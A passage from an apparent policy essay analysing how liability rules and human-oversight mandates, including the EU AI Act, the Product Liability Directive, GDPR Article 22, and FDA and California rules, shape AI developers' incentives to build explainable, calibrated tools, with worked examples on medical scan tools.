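The developer's gain depends on whether buyers notice the doctor's extra liability. Switching from the first row to the second saves the developer 0.15*L* and costs the doctor an extra 0.108*L*. A buyer who understands this and pays the doctor's damages will want a discount of at least 0.108*L*. That leaves the developer with at most 0.042*L*, the amount by which total damages fall. The developer then gains only from the harm that the explanations prevent, not from shifting the blame. If buyers don't notice the extra liability, the developer keeps the whole 0.15*L*.

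The last row shows what happens if an oversight mandate leads courts to make the doctor pay for every error, regardless of what the doctor could see. The developer has no liability left to shift, so the motive that Wei and colleagues describe disappears. But the opaque tool now costs the doctor 0.30*L*, so anyone with a diligence above 0.5 would then prefer the explainable one. The developer will build it only if buyers can recognise a legible tool and will pay for it, as price pass-through always requires.

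The developer may have little liability to shift even without a mandate, since claims against doctors are easier to prove. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 litigated product liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. A developer that patients seldom sue has little reason to pay for an explanation that would protect it from their claims. The argument should therefore be strongest in places such as the United States, where, according to Wei and colleagues, product claims are frequent and bring substantial compensation.

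The model also assumes that a doctor using the Oracle can only agree or disagree with it, and cannot read the scan and follow their own judgement. Suppose instead that the doctor can, that their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, and that the diagnosis is yes or no. With damages split as before, a doctor who is right more than about 82% of the time would pay less by following their own reading than by always agreeing with a tool that is right 70% of the time. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the doctor would have to be right more than 97% of the time. Opaque tools therefore encourage blind agreement mainly when they are very accurate.

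The other simplification is that the doctor pays for every mistake, including those that no amount of diligence would have prevented, which may make the Colleague look worse for doctors than it is. Under the legal test Wei and colleagues describe, a doctor is liable only if another doctor in similar circumstances would have spotted the error. A diligent doctor would then pay nothing for an unavoidable mistake, and more doctors would favour the explainable tool. The patient might also get nothing, since the developer is no longer liable either.

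### Explanations that only document a warning

In the model, *E* measures how much an explanation helps the doctor catch errors, but the doctor becomes more liable just by receiving an explanation. In practice, a developer could supply an explanation that adds to the doctor's liability without helping the doctor catch errors.

A scan tool might outline a suspicious nodule and show three similar cases with confirmed diagnoses. The radiologist can compare them and perhaps see that the outlined nodule is a blood vessel. Another tool might print the same note on every report, saying that accuracy falls in patients with scarred lungs and that the radiologist should use clinical judgement. The note may be true, and the developer can use it as evidence of having disclosed the risk, but it hardly helps the radiologist interpret a particular scan.

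The third row of the table shows such a note, assuming courts treat it as a real explanation. The doctor has no reason to assess anything and always agrees, so the share of wrong decisions stays at 30%, but the doctor now pays for all of them. If the buyer doesn't notice the shift in liability, the developer gains the same 0.15*L* from the note as from the useful explanation. The developer would then choose whichever is cheaper to produce, which is surely the note. Kroll and colleagues suspect developers of adding interpretability features for this kind of reason. An informed buyer would want a discount of 0.15*L* for the note, which would cancel the developer's gain.

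Wei and colleagues argue that the manufacturer could be solely liable if an explanation doesn't match the system's actual reasoning and misleads a diligent doctor. That should deter false explanations, at least where a claimant can prove the mismatch. It doesn't deter useless explanations and may even encourage them, because a vague statement is harder to prove false than a specific one.

The reply therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Wei and colleagues draw. Liability that depends on what the reviewer could see gives developers a reason to supply something that counts as an explanation. But unless courts or buyers can tell which explanations help reviewers catch errors, it does not reward developers for supplying those. Whether even well-designed explanations help reviewers has to be tested by experiment.

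### Interpretability as a way to lower insurance premiums

*Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) models the investment decision that Wei and colleagues leave out. In the model, patients sue the developer, who buys liability insurance. The insurer charges more for a tool with a larger tail risk, defined here as the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

They represent interpretability by ζ, which runs from 0 for a black box to 1 for full transparency. If the premium for a black box is *A*, the premium for an interpretable tool is

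*A*(1 − ξ*g*(ζ))

Here ξ is the largest share of the risk that human reviewers can remove, and *g*(ζ) rises from 0 to 1 as interpretability lets them remove more of it. Interpretability costs the developer *c*(ζ). The developer saves the most by investing until

*c*′(ζ) = *A*ξ*g*′(ζ)

At that point, spending another dollar on interpretability lowers the premium by one dollar. Interpretability is profitable in this model because a liable developer profits whenever someone else catches an error, and Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that reviewers catch more errors when a tool is more interpretable.

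If a mandate moves liability away from the developer, the premium *A* in the formula falls, and so does the best level of interpretability. With the cost and benefit curves in Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's case study, that level rises with the two-thirds power of the premium, so a mandate that halved the developer's premium would cut interpretability by about 37%. This puts a number on the original claim that mandates weaken developers' incentives to build legible AI. However, if the liability moves to a hospital, the hospital's insurer could offer a similar discount for using a legible tool, and the hospital would pass some of that saving on to the developer by paying more for the tool.

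The paper's case study covers AI-assisted mammography. There, ζ becomes the share of examinations that a radiologist reviews, and the results are 0.33 for routine screening and 0.46 for diagnostic examinations. The cost is the radiologist's fee, $34.93 for a screening examination and $45.29 for a diagnostic one, so these results do not measure how much a developer would spend on making its tool understandable. By the paper's formula, reviewing those shares would lower the premium by about 10% for screening and about 16% for diagnostic examinations. A firm that counted its uninsured losses and the cost of holding capital against them, as well as the premium, would have every examination reviewed.

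Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki suggest that insurers could give discounts for interpretability features they can verify. An insurer is better placed than a single hospital to judge these features, because it can compare claims from many hospitals and learn which features go with fewer missed tumours. It would need enough claims, though, and Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki had no history of AI lawsuits, so they had to build their scenarios from ordinary malpractice data.

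### Explainability that blurs responsibility

Wei and colleagues hold that an explanation makes it clearer who is to blame. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) conclude the opposite in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, where they describe an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and clear responsibility.

They use the theory of computation to classify how a person and a machine can work together. The machine runs a procedure and sometimes asks the person a question. A question counts as a real one only if different answers can lead to different results. This gives three main arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner:

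- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine proposes one route, and the driver can only accept it or stop the process.
- In *endpoint action*, the machine offers several routes, and the driver picks one.
- In *involved interaction*, the machine and the driver plan the trip together, with the driver's answers shaping each later step.

In involved interaction, each real question tells the person something about what the machine is doing. This replaces one large black box with a series of smaller ones, and Chiodo and colleagues consider the arrangement the most explainable. But after twenty exchanges it may be impossible to tell whose contribution caused a bad result. This is easy to tell with endpoint action, because a single person makes a single choice at the end.

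The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different kinds of explanation. The AI Colleague gives the doctor a finished diagnosis with reasons, which the doctor accepts or rejects. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, that is close to endpoint action, where responsibility is easy to assign. The explainability they describe comes instead from the human and the AI sharing the work. A developer that wants to transfer blame would therefore prefer a tool that explains its output once, just before the doctor signs, to one that the doctor can question and redirect along the way, though the second may well be more useful to the doctor.

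The trade-off may be more avoidable than Chiodo and colleagues suggest. If the system keeps a record of the exchange, an investigator could rerun it with one of the doctor's answers changed and see whether the result changes. This would be harder if the changed answer led the machine to ask different questions afterwards, but it would often reveal which step mattered. Chiodo and colleagues argue for the trade-off informally, and their mathematical classification doesn't include liability.

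Blurred responsibility can help or hurt a developer, depending on the rules of proof. It protects the developer if a patient must show exactly what the machine did wrong. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could borrow from British cases in which several employers had exposed a worker to asbestos and the worker developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Nobody could establish whose asbestos caused the disease, so the courts made each employer pay according to its share of the exposure. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would pay for some of the harm even if nobody could trace the error, so it would gain less from making errors hard to trace.

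### Developers that choose how much to automate

A developer can also change who is liable by changing how often a person has to act. In *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, Langlais and Li study a monopolist that invests in the autonomy of a machine that either operates by itself or is driven by a human. The mode determines which law applies to an accident.

*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) examines the developer's choice of autonomy in more detail. It focuses on user inattention, whereas their later paper on advisory algorithms deals with over-reliance. In the model, the AI handles some situations alone and leaves the rest to its user. The more situations the AI handles, the less attentive the user becomes, and the more harm the user does when they have to act.

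Their numerical example has two versions of the AI. Each intervention costs the user 40 in effort. An inattentive user also causes average harm of 20 per intervention with the low-autonomy version and 30 with the high-autonomy one. A quarter of users are naive, meaning they ignore this harm when deciding what the AI is worth to them. The profits below assume a price low enough for everyone to buy.

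| Autonomy | Share of situations that need the user | Total expected cost to society | Developer's profit, user liable | Developer's profit, developer liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 60% | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 20% | 39 | 7 | 1 |

In this example, high autonomy is best for society. A developer that pays no damages chooses low autonomy, because naive users won't pay extra for a version that causes less harm. Under full liability, the developer chooses high autonomy. But it can then raise its profit from 1 to 2 by charging 42 and selling only to users who understand their own inattention. The naive users, who are a quarter of all users, then go without the AI, although they would cause less harm with it. If all users are aware of their inattention and can make an effort to stay alert, the best rule puts all the liability on users, as it does for unbiased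 users in the later paper.

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, consider products such as self-driving cars, in which both the AI and the human user can make mistakes that injure others. The AI also carries a small risk of harm too large for any company to pay for. Since the developer does not bear all of that risk, it may make the product too autonomous. Chen and Hua find that making the developer pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can reduce this excess autonomy and benefit society, even when it also reduces research and development. In the published version, they add that regulation can work better than liability when the research is aimed at the extreme risk.

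The two models reach different conclusions about whether developers automate too little or too much, largely because their assumptions about the machine differ. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that only people cause harm, so more autonomy makes accidents less likely in their model as long as inattention doesn't cancel the benefit. In Chen and Hua's model, the machine itself can cause a catastrophe.

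In neither model can the developer help the person do a better job. A developer could invest in legibility by having a car tell its driver ten seconds in advance that it is about to hand over control, and why. But in Obidzinski and Oytana's main model, the driver's attention depends only on how much the AI does by itself, so a developer facing more liability can respond only by leaving the driver less to do. Real developers are probably tempted to do the same, since taking the person out of a case also removes the need to explain it to anyone. A mandate that requires a person to decide every case would prevent this. A developer that still bore some liability would then have to reduce it through accuracy or legibility, so the mandate could increase spending on both.

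### Records that help the plaintiff

Another drawback of developer liability is that calibrating a tool or testing its explanations reveals where the tool fails, and those findings may later become evidence against the developer in court.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes this problem for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. A company that tests its product carefully can point to the tests as proof of reasonable care. But the same records can help a plaintiff show that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger. Such knowledge can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. A purely self-interested company may therefore prefer not to test, or not to record what it learned. The same pattern appears in litigation over toxic substances. Ramakrishnan expects it to be stronger in AI, because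 makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods face regulators who can demand testing and disclosure, while AI developers mostly do not. Medical AI is a partial exception, since American regulators clear many of these tools before sale.

Ramakrishnan doubts that replacing negligence with strict liability would solve the problem. A plaintiff would no longer need to prove carelessness, but evidence of it would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability also makes evidence about *causation* more dangerous to the developer, since a plaintiff who can show that the product caused the harm has little else to prove.

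Ramakrishnan considers a developer deciding how to release a model that criminals could use for cyberattacks. If customers reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can log what they do with it. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, victims will find it much harder to show that an attacker used it. The riskier release thus protects the developer from lawsuits. Under negligence, the developer must weigh that advantage against the chance that a court will find the release itself careless. Strict liability doesn't add that risk, because the developer's reasons for choosing the riskier release don't matter.

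A negligence rule also produces more information after an accident. A plaintiff who must prove fault will examine the developer's precautions and internal debates, and publicity about the findings can hurt a company more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan nevertheless concludes that negligence is worse than strict liability in one respect, presumably because a record of known risks helps to prove fault as well as causation. Any rule that makes the developer pay compensation will discourage some investigation.

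Fear of litigation threatens some parts of legibility more than others. Calibration is the most exposed, because the developer has to collect patients' outcomes to measure it. For the scan tool, the result might be a table showing that the tool misses one tumour in six among patients with scarred lungs. The developer could use that table to warn radiologists, but a patient's lawyer would also request it as evidence. Detailed logs of individual outputs carry the same risk, as do tests of whether explanations reflect the system's real reasoning. Generic explanations that nobody has tested are less exposed, as are simple points-based scores, whose rules are already visible to everyone. Developers could therefore favour features that document a warning while avoiding the measurements that would make it useful.

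If an oversight mandate moves liability from the developer to the reviewer, the developer has less to gain from preventing errors but also less to fear from discovering them. Some developers might measure calibration more openly if the doctor would be sued instead of them. None of the models includes both effects, so they can't show which is larger.

Ramakrishnan proposes penalising developers for staying ignorant of their systems' risks. A legislature could impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or that never hired independent experts to look for such risks. After a missed tumour, a developer that had avoided measuring its tool's calibration would then pay more than one that had measured it and published the results. Ramakrishnan doubts that these penalties would be enough for the most advanced models,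 and argues that the law should require developers to investigate their risks before anyone is hurt, with independent parties checking that they do. For the scan tool, that would mean a design duty to measure calibration, regardless of who pays for missed tumours.

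## What oversight laws ask of developers and reviewers

The EU's AI Act already combines its reviewer duty with a design duty roughly like the one Ramakrishnan recommends, although neither applies yet. Other laws put duties only on the reviewer's side, or release a company from a duty once a person takes part in the decision. If oversight mandates do weaken developers' incentives, the effect should appear under these other laws.

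### Who has to do what under the AI Act

The Act's high-risk category covers a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It also covers AI in products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices and probably the scan-reading tool from the earlier examples.

In the amended text published by the European Commission, Article 13 of the Act requires developers, which the Act calls "providers", to make their systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are running. Article 26 sets out what deployers must do.

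| Matter | Developer's duty (Articles 13 and 14) | Deployer's duty (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding outputs | Enable reviewers to interpret them correctly | Assign reviewers with competence, training, authority and support |
| Limits of the system | State its accuracy and what could change it | Follow the instructions for use |
| Over-reliance | Enable reviewers to stay aware of the tendency | No separate duty |
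| Overruling the system | Let reviewers disregard or reverse outputs and stop the system | Give reviewers the authority to do so |
| Logs | Describe how to collect and interpret them | Keep them for at least six months |
| Problems in use | Covered by other articles | Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use if necessary |

Articles 13 and 14 cover interpretation more fully than calibration. The developer must state the accuracy it found in testing, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that affect it. But neither article mentions confidence scores, or whether they match actual frequencies. A scan tool could be accurately described as right 99% of the time without giving the radiologist any indication of which results are likely to be wrong. The instructions must describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a developer whose tool has no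 such features may have nothing to describe.

Article 14 also lets the developer provide for oversight by building measures into the system where that is technically feasible, by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The developer of the scan tool could build a display that flags doubtful scans, or just write in the instructions that a radiologist must read every scan before looking at the tool's answer. The instruction takes almost no work to write, and Article 26 obliges the hospital to follow it. The developer therefore writes part of the standard a court may later use to judge the hospital, and a demanding instruction could protect the developer even if no busy department could comply with it. A regulator might object that people can't effectively oversee such a tool, and that Article 14 requires effective oversight to be possible whatever the instructions contain.

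Article 26 puts the reviewer duty on the hospital and doesn't make the radiologist personally answerable. National negligence law, not the three articles, determines who compensates an injured patient, and a hospital's breach of Article 26 would presumably count against it in a negligence claim.

Regulators will be able to fine either side up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The fines give developers an incentive that doesn't depend on patients suing or on buyers recognising a legible tool. The strength of that incentive will depend largely on the European harmonised standards because, as the European Commission explains, regulators will presume that a developer who follows them complies with the high-risk requirements. The standards could add a lot of legibility if they require trials with radiologists reading difficult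 scans, but would add little if they only require a well-written manual.

### The delay, and a reason to leave old designs alone

In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. The legislators postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

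Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same design, so a developer that sells its first unit in July 2028 can keep selling identical ones for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but a private hospital could still buy an exempt scan tool after that date.

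This gives a developer with an older product a reason to leave it unchanged. Suppose the developer wants to add a calibrated confidence display. If that counts as a significant design change, the developer must bring the entire system into compliance, with the documentation and assessment that requires. The display might be worth adding on its own, but not once the cost of compliance is included. The law would then discourage the kind of improvement that Articles 13 and 14 are meant to produce, at least for a while.

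The Omnibus also treats industries differently. For AI in medical devices and several other products, the Commission can limit the developer's duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where sector law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by August 2027. The power does not extend to Article 26, so a hospital could keep its full reviewer duty while medical device law replaced part of the developer's design duty. By contrast, Article 26 will no longer apply to AI in machines, but the Commission must write requirements reflecting the Act's design duties into machinery law by August 2028.

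A researcher could later compare what developers in the two industries spent on legibility, but surgical and factory robots differ in so many other ways that this comparison alone would prove little.

### Product liability when nobody can explain the error

The EU's new compensation rules are due much sooner. Member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. At least Austria looks likely to be late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until Austria passes a law, patients there generally can't enforce the directive against a private developer.

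The European Parliament and the Council adopted *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* in 2024. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Liability is strict, but the patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

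The directive largely rules out one step in the argument, that a reviewer's responsibility reduces the developer's. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause harm, the developer still owes the injured person full compensation. Suppose a defective scan tool misses a tumour, the radiologist carelessly agrees, and the patient's loss is €500,000. The patient can collect all of it from the developer. The developer may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law, and if a court splits the loss equally, the developer recovers €250,000. No contract can limit what the developer owes the patient, but the developer and the hospital can agree on who finally pays.

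Reviewers who are themselves injured have less protection. If a defective driving system injures its inattentive driver, the driver's fault can reduce or remove the developer's liability.

An oversight mandate can also help the developer earlier in the case, when the court decides whether the tool was defective. The court has to consider both the instructions and how people could foreseeably use the product. The developer will argue that nobody was entitled to expect the tool to be safe on its own, because the law and the instructions both required a radiologist to check it. The patient can reply that over-reliance is foreseeable, since Article 14 of the AI Act explicitly mentions it. Courts have not yet had a chance to weigh these arguments.

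Patients have tended to sue doctors partly because they cannot prove a defect inside opaque software. The directive deals with this problem in stages:

1. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit this to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
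2. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
4. If the patient still faces excessive difficulty in proving the case after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, it is enough to show that a defect or a causal link is *likely*. The court then presumes it.

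The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. But to do so it needs evidence about what its system did.

This makes opacity costly, as an invented example shows. Ten patients each sue for €500,000 over a missed tumour, and each can show that a defect is likely. If the tool keeps good records, experts can work out what happened. They find a defect in six cases, and the developer pays €3 million. If the tool is opaque, nobody can tell what happened in most cases, so the side with the burden of proof usually loses.

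| | Patient must prove the defect | Court presumes a likely defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tool with good records | 6 patients win, €3m | 6 patients win, €3m |
| Opaque tool | 1 patient wins, €0.5m | 9 patients win, €4.5m |

Opacity saves the developer €2.5 million under the ordinary burden of proof but costs it €1.5 million under the presumption. The top row doesn't change, because a patient who can use good records doesn't face excessive difficulty proving the claim and so doesn't need the presumption.

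However, this rewards legibility to a court. An expert can use a detailed log to work out three years later why the tool missed a tumour, even if the log gave the radiologist no help on the day. Measuring calibration can serve both purposes, because developers can use the same figures to warn radiologists and to show a judge that the tool performed as promised. On-screen explanations do this less well, since they may be useful to a doctor but worthless as evidence.

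Developers may also respond by keeping fewer records. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* observes that the presumption for non-disclosure gives manufacturers a powerful incentive to cooperate. But the disclosure duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a developer that never measured calibration has no results to withhold, which creates the incentive to stay ignorant that Ramakrishnan describes. The patient could still rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a missing accuracy test could also breach a mandatory safety rule, which could give the patient another way to obtain a presumption. Until then, a developer that avoids testing runs a smaller risk.

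Developers also have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is objective, so a developer that could have found the defect with known methods gains nothing by not looking. The defence therefore favours opaque systems less than it first appears to.

The directive covers only death, personal injury, and damage to private property or data, so a person whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects cannot use it. The Commission withdrew a broader proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. It would have applied to fault by anyone who influenced an AI system and to any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination, as EUbusiness explains. It would also have eased the claimant's burden of proof when a defendant broke the AI Act's high-risk requirements, according to the European Commission's proposal.

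For tools that only advise, though, the withdrawal took away very little, because the draft did not apply when an AI system had merely provided information for a decision, as the think tank cep noted. Wilson and colleagues criticise this exclusion. The drafters reasoned that a court could trace the harm to the person who decided, as in any other case. That reasoning leaves out the possibility that the person could not have known the advice was wrong.

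*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament are still arguing over whether to revive the rules. One of them, Brando Benifei, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new proposal in an interview with Jahangir, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).

### When adding a person removes a duty

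Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is an older rule with a similar weakness. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The rule has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand that a human intervene and contest the decision.

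Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank that has an employee approve every refusal can argue that it doesn't apply. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, concludes that companies can avoid the law's protections merely by setting up review departments, and that this shifts the burden to reviewers who have little power. That probably goes too far, because Europe's data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But Article 22 does not require the system's developer to make competent review possible.

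In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it described its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, since lenders decide whom to lend to. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the agency could say it hadn't decided anything and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated it.

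This is close to the situation that worries critics of oversight mandates. The Court responded by shifting responsibility to the company that produces the score, which is no longer protected by the involvement of a lender's employee who routinely follows it. The ruling may also reward useful review, because a lender that weighs the score against other evidence is less likely to be drawing strongly on it.

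In February 2025 the Court held that such a company must give a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. The case arose after a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computing step would be enough, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then balances the two sides' interests.

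A credit agency must now be able to explain individual results, at least when lenders rely heavily on its scores. This gives it a real incentive to invest in explanation and, to some degree, in interpretability, since the explanation must match what the system actually did. The requirement has little bearing on calibration, and the explanation goes to the applicant, not the reviewer, who might have prevented the mistake.

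The rulings also don't reach every developer. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet produced the scores themselves, using personal data they controlled. If a company only licenses scoring software to a bank, the duty to explain the result will usually fall on the bank, and the developer will feel pressure only if the bank refuses to buy software it can't explain. As with price pass-through, the pressure reaches the developer through the buyer, but here the buyer has a specific legal reason to ask for explainable software.

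### When relief depends on what the reviewer can understand

American medical device law offers developers a more direct reward. A 2016 statute excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so its developer does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
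2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

Under the fourth condition, the exclusion applies only if doctors can review the basis for a tool's suggestions. A company that sells a tool for choosing antibiotics, for example, can avoid the cost and delay of FDA clearance by showing doctors which guidelines and patient data led to a suggestion. Here, having a human reviewer strengthens the developer's incentive to make the tool legible, contrary to the claim.

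The reward has limits. It does not extend to the scan-reading tool, because software that analyses images is a device however well its outputs are explained. The developer also judges whether its product qualifies, although the FDA can later disagree. The FDA's guidance recommends that the developer describe in plain language the tool's purpose, inputs, logic or methods, underlying data and validation results, and that the tool point out missing patient information. It does not call for an interpretable model, and a developer could do much of this for a neural network whose individual outputs nobody can follow.

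Under guidance the FDA relaxed in January 2026, the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. More products can therefore avoid clearance, so the fourth condition, which concerns doctors' ability to review the recommendation, matters more. The statute does not require developers to test whether doctors can do this in practice.

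California's privacy regulator included a similar condition in its rules on automated decisions, but the exemption goes to the deployer. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or healthcare, must notify people, explain the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses already using such technology must comply from 1 January 2027. These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output without "human involvement".

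A reviewer's work counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer that has an untrained clerk review hiring scores is therefore still subject to the rules. This closes the simplest version of the loophole Clyde describes.

The developer of the hiring tool has no duty under the definition, but its customers now have a reason to want a tool that their staff can interpret. It is unclear how strong that reason is. A business might argue that its staff can interpret a score because they have learned that 80 or more means "strong candidate", but that would only teach them how to use the score, not when it is likely to be wrong. If the regulator accepts that kind of training, the business can buy an opaque tool and give its staff a short course.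 If the regulator checks whether reviewers can recognise a bad output, the business will need help from the developer and will presumably pay for it.

### A duty on the reviewer alone

Another California law places its duties almost entirely on the reviewer. Since January 2025, health insurers may not let an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can make that decision. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

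The law also regulates the tool by placing duties on the insurer. The insurer must ensure that the tool uses the patient's individual information and does not rely solely on group data. It must also review the tool's performance periodically and make the tool available to state inspectors. A software company that only sells the tool has no duties under the law, and the law does not require the tool to show the clinician why it recommended a denial.

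The law does not formally release the developer from any obligation, so it could affect legibility only through what insurers want to buy. An insurer that faces penalties or successful appeals benefits from a tool that helps clinicians notice bad recommendations. But denials also save the insurer money, and examining each one carefully takes clinicians more time, so an insurer might well prefer a tool that produces a tidy summary for the clinician to sign.

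Unlike the buyers in the economic models, an insurer could fully understand legibility and still not want it, because much of the harm from a wrong denial falls on the patient. Requiring a clinician to make the decision doesn't change the insurer's incentive unless someone checks how clinicians decide.

### Regulating the person and the machine together

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that legislators often add a reviewer without working out what the reviewer is supposed to achieve. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for something algorithms do badly, assuming that the strengths of the two will simply add together. The combination has problems of its own, such as over-reliance.

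Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a human might play, including correcting errors, justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing the process down and being accountable for the result. They recommend that regulators decide which role they want the human to play. That choice affects how legible the tool must be. A radiologist who is there to catch errors needs to know when the tool is likely to be wrong, while one who is there to be accountable needs only to sign off on the result. If a law doesn't specify the role, a developer can build for whichever is cheaper to support.

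Their main proposal is to regulate the human and the machine as one system, including the technology's design, the people who use it and the organisation around them. They cite the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as successful examples, and the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an "anti-example". The final Act is somewhat closer to their approach because Article 26 requires trained reviewers with authority and support. However, none of Articles 13, 14 and 26 requires anyone to measure how well the reviewer and the tool perform together.

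In the earlier hospital group example, radiologists miss 60 errors with the opaque tool and 30 with the legible one. A rule about the tool's own accuracy would treat the two versions as equal. A rule that allowed radiologists using the tool to miss at most 40 errors would keep the opaque version off the market, so the developer would have to consider what radiologists can see.

The developer could also pass by cutting the tool's errors by a little over a third and leaving it opaque, so such a rule would favour legibility only where it is the cheaper way to protect patients. These tests are also harder to run than tests of software, because radiologists differ from one another, get used to a tool over time, and may look more carefully during a trial than in routine work.

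The table gives the likely effect of each rule on developers' incentives, assuming that someone enforces it.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Relief for the developer | Likely effect on the incentive to build legible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Developer | None in general, but older designs are exempt until they change | Raises it for new products, may lower it for exempt ones |
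| AI Act, Article 26 (same dates) | Deployer | Can leave some oversight measures to the deployer | Lowers it if instructions can replace design |
| Product Liability Directive (products sold after 8 December 2026) | Developer | None for a third party's mistake, but required checks may help it deny a defect | Raises it, mainly for records that courts can use |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Anyone at fault | Would have excluded AI that only informed a decision | Would have lowered it for advisory tools |
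| GDPR Article 22, after the two rulings | Whoever makes the decision, including some producers of scores | Meaningful human review can take a decision outside the rule | Raises it for explanations by score producers, unclear for software vendors |
| FDA decision-support exclusion | Developer, if it wants the exclusion | No FDA clearance if professionals can review the basis | Raises it, but not for tools that analyse images |
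| California's automated-decision rules (from January 2027) | Deployer | None directly | Raises it slightly through demand from buyers |
| California's rule on insurance denials | Insurer and clinician | None formally, but it has no duty to help the clinician | Little effect, or lowers it if insurers want quick approval |

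## The learned-intermediary rule and vendor contracts

The US has no equivalent of the EU's new Product Liability Directive. If an AI tool missed a patient's tumour, a claim against the developer would rest mainly on state tort law, and the developer could invoke the learned-intermediary rule, under which drug and device makers need to warn only the doctor. An oversight mandate guarantees that there is a doctor to warn. The developer can then shift much of the remaining liability to the hospital by contract.

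### A drug company that lost

The phrase "learned intermediary" appears to come from the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), a federal appeals decision about the drug Aralen. Maxine Cornish took it daily for about four years, and it permanently damaged her eyesight. The drug harmed the retina in a small percentage of patients, and nobody could predict which ones. The first journal article to describe the condition appeared in October 1959, almost a year after she started. Sterling Drug added the risk to a product card in 1960, but the jury could have found that doctors didn't regularly look at these cards. The company wrote to every doctor in January 1963, the month after she stopped taking the drug.

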